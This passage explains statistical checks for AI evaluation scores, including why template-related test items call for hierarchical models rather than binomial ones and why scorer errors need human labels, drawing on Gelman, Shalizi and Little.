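Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 items, ten from each of ten templates. It passes all ten items in seven of the templates, and seven, three and zero items in the other three. Under the binomial model, the variance of the template totals should be about 1.6. Here it is 13.1, and fewer than one simulated data set in a million would show so much variation. The analyst then adds template differences to the binomial model, which leads to the hierarchical analysis described earlier.

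What the check can find depends on which feature the analyst compares. If the analyst compares only the total number of passes, the real total of 80 falls near the middle of the simulated totals, however strongly the items are related. Gelman and Shalizi accept this limitation and, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, say that passing a check is evidence for a model only if the check would probably have failed had the model been wrong. Critics also object that these checks use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, which can make them too easy to pass.

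Expanding a model can reveal things that a wider interval would not. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of income and voting in US states. Its first model gave each state its own baseline but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere, and graphs showed that it fitted badly. When the analysts let the effect vary by state, they found a much larger voting gap between rich and poor in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. A sandwich correction would have given a better interval for the single common effect but would not have revealed this difference.

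### Errors that leave no trace in the data

A predictive check can't detect an unreliable scorer, because a binomial model reproduces the scorer's flags perfectly whatever the real failure rate is. Like the sandwich variance, it also can't detect that items are related if every result is a pass or if nobody recorded which items share a template.

A more elaborate Bayesian model doesn't remove the problem. Gelman and Shalizi find it "somewhat dubious" to claim that a prior on quantities the data can't identify solves it, and they prefer to report the range of values the data allow.

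A model's errors can also be too small to detect but large enough to ruin coverage. Little discusses a 1983 study by Hansen, Madow and Tepping of surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. A model that ignored the groups gave seriously biased estimates even when it looked plausible in diagnostic checks. Little warns that in a large sample, slight differences between groups can produce a bias larger than the random error.

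Little recommends putting known features of the sampling design into the model without waiting for a check to show that they are needed. An evaluator who wrote ten rewordings of each template already knows that the items are related, and should model the templates even if the results show no sign of that relationship. Scorer errors and unrepresentative requests require new data instead, namely human labels for the errors and a sample of real traffic for the requests.
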